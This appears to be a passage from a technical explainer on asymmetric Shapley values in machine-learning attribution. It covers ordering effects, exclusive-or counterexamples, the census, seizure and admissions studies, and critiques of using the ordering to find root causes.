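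Such a rule is not linear. Suppose both features contain a signal A with variance 1, and each also contains its own random sign. Let T be A plus the product of the two signs. Each feature alone explains a variance of 1 and the pair explains 2, so W is zero and both features get 1. If the two parts of T are explained separately, the credits change. For A, the features are copies, so X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0. For the product of the signs, the dividend is positive, and X1 again gets 1 and X2 gets 0. The separate credits add up to 2 and 0, whereas the credits for T as a whole are 1 and 1. The rule also makes little sense for single predictions, where a positive dividend means only that the combination raised the prediction.

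### Reasons for an order other than causes

In the three original examples, neither feature causes the other, so the ancestor-first rule gives each feature its Shapley value. The unequal credits arise only if the analyst puts X1 first for another reason.

Adding a third feature can bring some of the inequality back. Let T = X1 · X2 with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the dataset also records a consequence of X1 that has no influence on T. In the currency trader example, this could be a broker's fee on the amount held. The rule requires the amount to come before the fee but lets the exchange rate enter anywhere. The amount comes before the exchange rate in two of the three permitted orders, so it gets 1/3 of the credit instead of 1/2. The exchange rate gets 2/3, and the fee gets nothing because it adds no information once the amount is known.

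If the dataset records k such consequences, the exchange rate has k + 2 possible positions, and only one of them is before the amount. The amount therefore gets 1/(k + 2) of the credit. With eight recorded consequences, its share is a tenth, although nothing about the trader's profit has changed. Analysts who use the rule to highlight root causes may thus reduce a cause's credit by measuring more of its effects.

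Features are often ordered by time. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. Any seizure lasts for the whole recording, so no part is systematically more informative than another. Symmetric Shapley values vary by less than a factor of ten across the steps. When earlier steps must come first, the credits fall by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the rest of the recording mostly repeats information from those steps. This is the expected result when shared information dominates.

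Another order comes from data ownership. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's performance among its training examples instead of its features. In one case, creators supply the original data and a packager adds modified versions. Under the symmetric rule, a packager could get half of the value by copying the whole dataset (a copier attack), but gets nothing for duplicates if the original data must come first.

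The packager's share equals the improvement that the added data bring to a model already trained on the originals. This protects the creators when the packager adds copies, but it can put them at a disadvantage when the contributions depend on each other. Suppose the creators supply recordings without labels and the packager supplies the labels. If a model can learn nothing from either alone, the same order gives the packager all the credit. The order in which the contributions arrived is not enough to determine whether that is fair payment.

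Lee and colleagues treat an early position as a reward, since a contributor evaluated early faces "less peer competition". They also recommend reporting how the credits change as a priority grows stronger, instead of a single set of credits. Such a report would show an analyst when a priority lowers the credit of the feature it was meant to favour. If X1 comes first with probability p, its credit is L(X1) + (1 − p)·W, which falls as p rises whenever W is positive. In the crime data, raising the probability that age comes first from 0.5 to 1 lowers its credit from 10.53% to 7.58%.

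### The census study

In their main demonstration on real data, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right for about 85% of people, compared with 76% for always choosing the more common class. They computed symmetric credits, then ordered credits that placed four features, including sex, before the other eight.

Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest ordered credit, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Frye and colleagues explain that sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which in turn help predict income. The symmetric rule divides the credit for this information among the features that contain it. The credits are averages over a million random samples, so their sampling noise should be small, but Frye and colleagues report only one network and one split of the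 data.

The dividends determine whether the features placed first get at least their Shapley value, as they did here. Both rules divide the dividends of sets within the first four features equally, so these dividends don't change the early features' credit. In any set that also contains at least one of the other eight, the early features lose their equal share, because one of the eight always comes last. An early feature therefore gets more than its Shapley value if the shares it loses add up to a negative amount, and less if they add up to a positive one. The census result suggests that shared information dominates in those data, but the order may not have the same effect in other data.

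Exclusive-or is a counterexample even when the credits divide accuracy, as they do in the census study. Frye and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a class drawn at random from the predicted probabilities is correct. For two fair coins, this chance is 50% with no features, 50% with the first coin and 100% with both, so the first coin gets 0 instead of its Shapley value of 25 percentage points.

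A feature introduced first can get no credit even when it causes and predicts the second. In the two-coin example, neither coin causes or predicts the other, but in the example of a coin with an imperfect copy, X1 causes X2 and predicts it correctly nine times in ten. The model uses X2 directly to tell whether the two differ. They differ in 10% of cases, so accuracy by this measure is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% with no features. It stays at 82% with X1 and rises to 100% with both. X1 therefore gets 0 in the ordered attribution, although its Shapley value is 9 percentage points.

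### Two readings of a late feature's credit

Frye and colleagues describe a descendant's credit as its "incremental effect upon specification". On this reading, the 96 credited to X2 in the square-of-a-sum example is correct. It measures how much learning X2 reduces the variance of T for someone who already knows X1, which is different from how much X2 would explain alone.

The seizure data support this reading. Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each time step, using all the data up to that step. The classifiers' accuracies closely matched the running totals of the ordered credits, so an engineer could use the credits to decide how much of the recording to keep. If the features come in two groups, the second group's total credit is the accuracy that a model would lose by dropping it. Symmetric Shapley values don't measure this loss, and the ordered credits wouldn't either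 if the surplus were removed from late features.

Answering some questions about discrimination also requires giving the later feature its full credit. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which men and women tend to apply to different departments. They considered it acceptable for the choice of department to affect admission, but not for gender to affect it in other ways. They therefore put department before gender to see what gender still added. In the first simulation, men and women had different admission rates only because of the departments they chose, and gender got no credit. In the second, men were also more likely to have an unrecorded referral that helped them get in. Gender then got credit even though it came after department, which revealed the unfair advantage.

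In those simulations, gender was also informative on its own. But suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply to each of two departments of the same size, and that one admits only men while the other admits only women, so admission is an exclusive-or of gender and department. Gender alone explains none of the variation in admissions, because half of the men and half of the women get in overall, but it explains all of it when introduced after department. That extra credit is the evidence of discrimination, and a method that limited gender to its stand-alone credit would miss it.

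Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric Shapley values aren't always reliable for finding root causes. Suppose calls in a mobile network drop exactly when a base station has a faulty setting and its load is heavy. Each condition is present 10% of the time, independently of the other. An engineer puts the setting first because someone chose it before the load arose. The setting gets about 9% of the explained variance and the load gets 91%, so the engineer might look for ways to reduce the load, even though correcting the setting would prevent every dropped call.

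The credits are still accurate about prediction. For a call that drops, the expected risk starts at 1%. Learning about the faulty setting raises it to 10%, and then learning about the heavy load raises it to 100%, so the setting gets 9 percentage points and the load gets 90. The engineer is wrong to read the setting's small credit as a small effect. The credit measures how well someone could predict the failure from the setting before knowing the load.

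Symmetric Shapley values would give each condition 49.5 points. This equal split fits with how removing either condition prevents the failure, but the engineer couldn't tell from it that removing one is enough. Symmetric and ordered Shapley values both divide a prediction among the features, whereas the engineer needs to know what would happen after a change to the network.

The objection by Kelen and colleagues is therefore strongest against using the order to rank root causes, a use that Frye and colleagues promote. It is much weaker when an analyst wants to know what a new measurement adds to those already available, as Martin and Haufe do in the diabetes example. Kelen and colleagues still write that the method "generally performs well" and recommend checking for interactions before relying on it.
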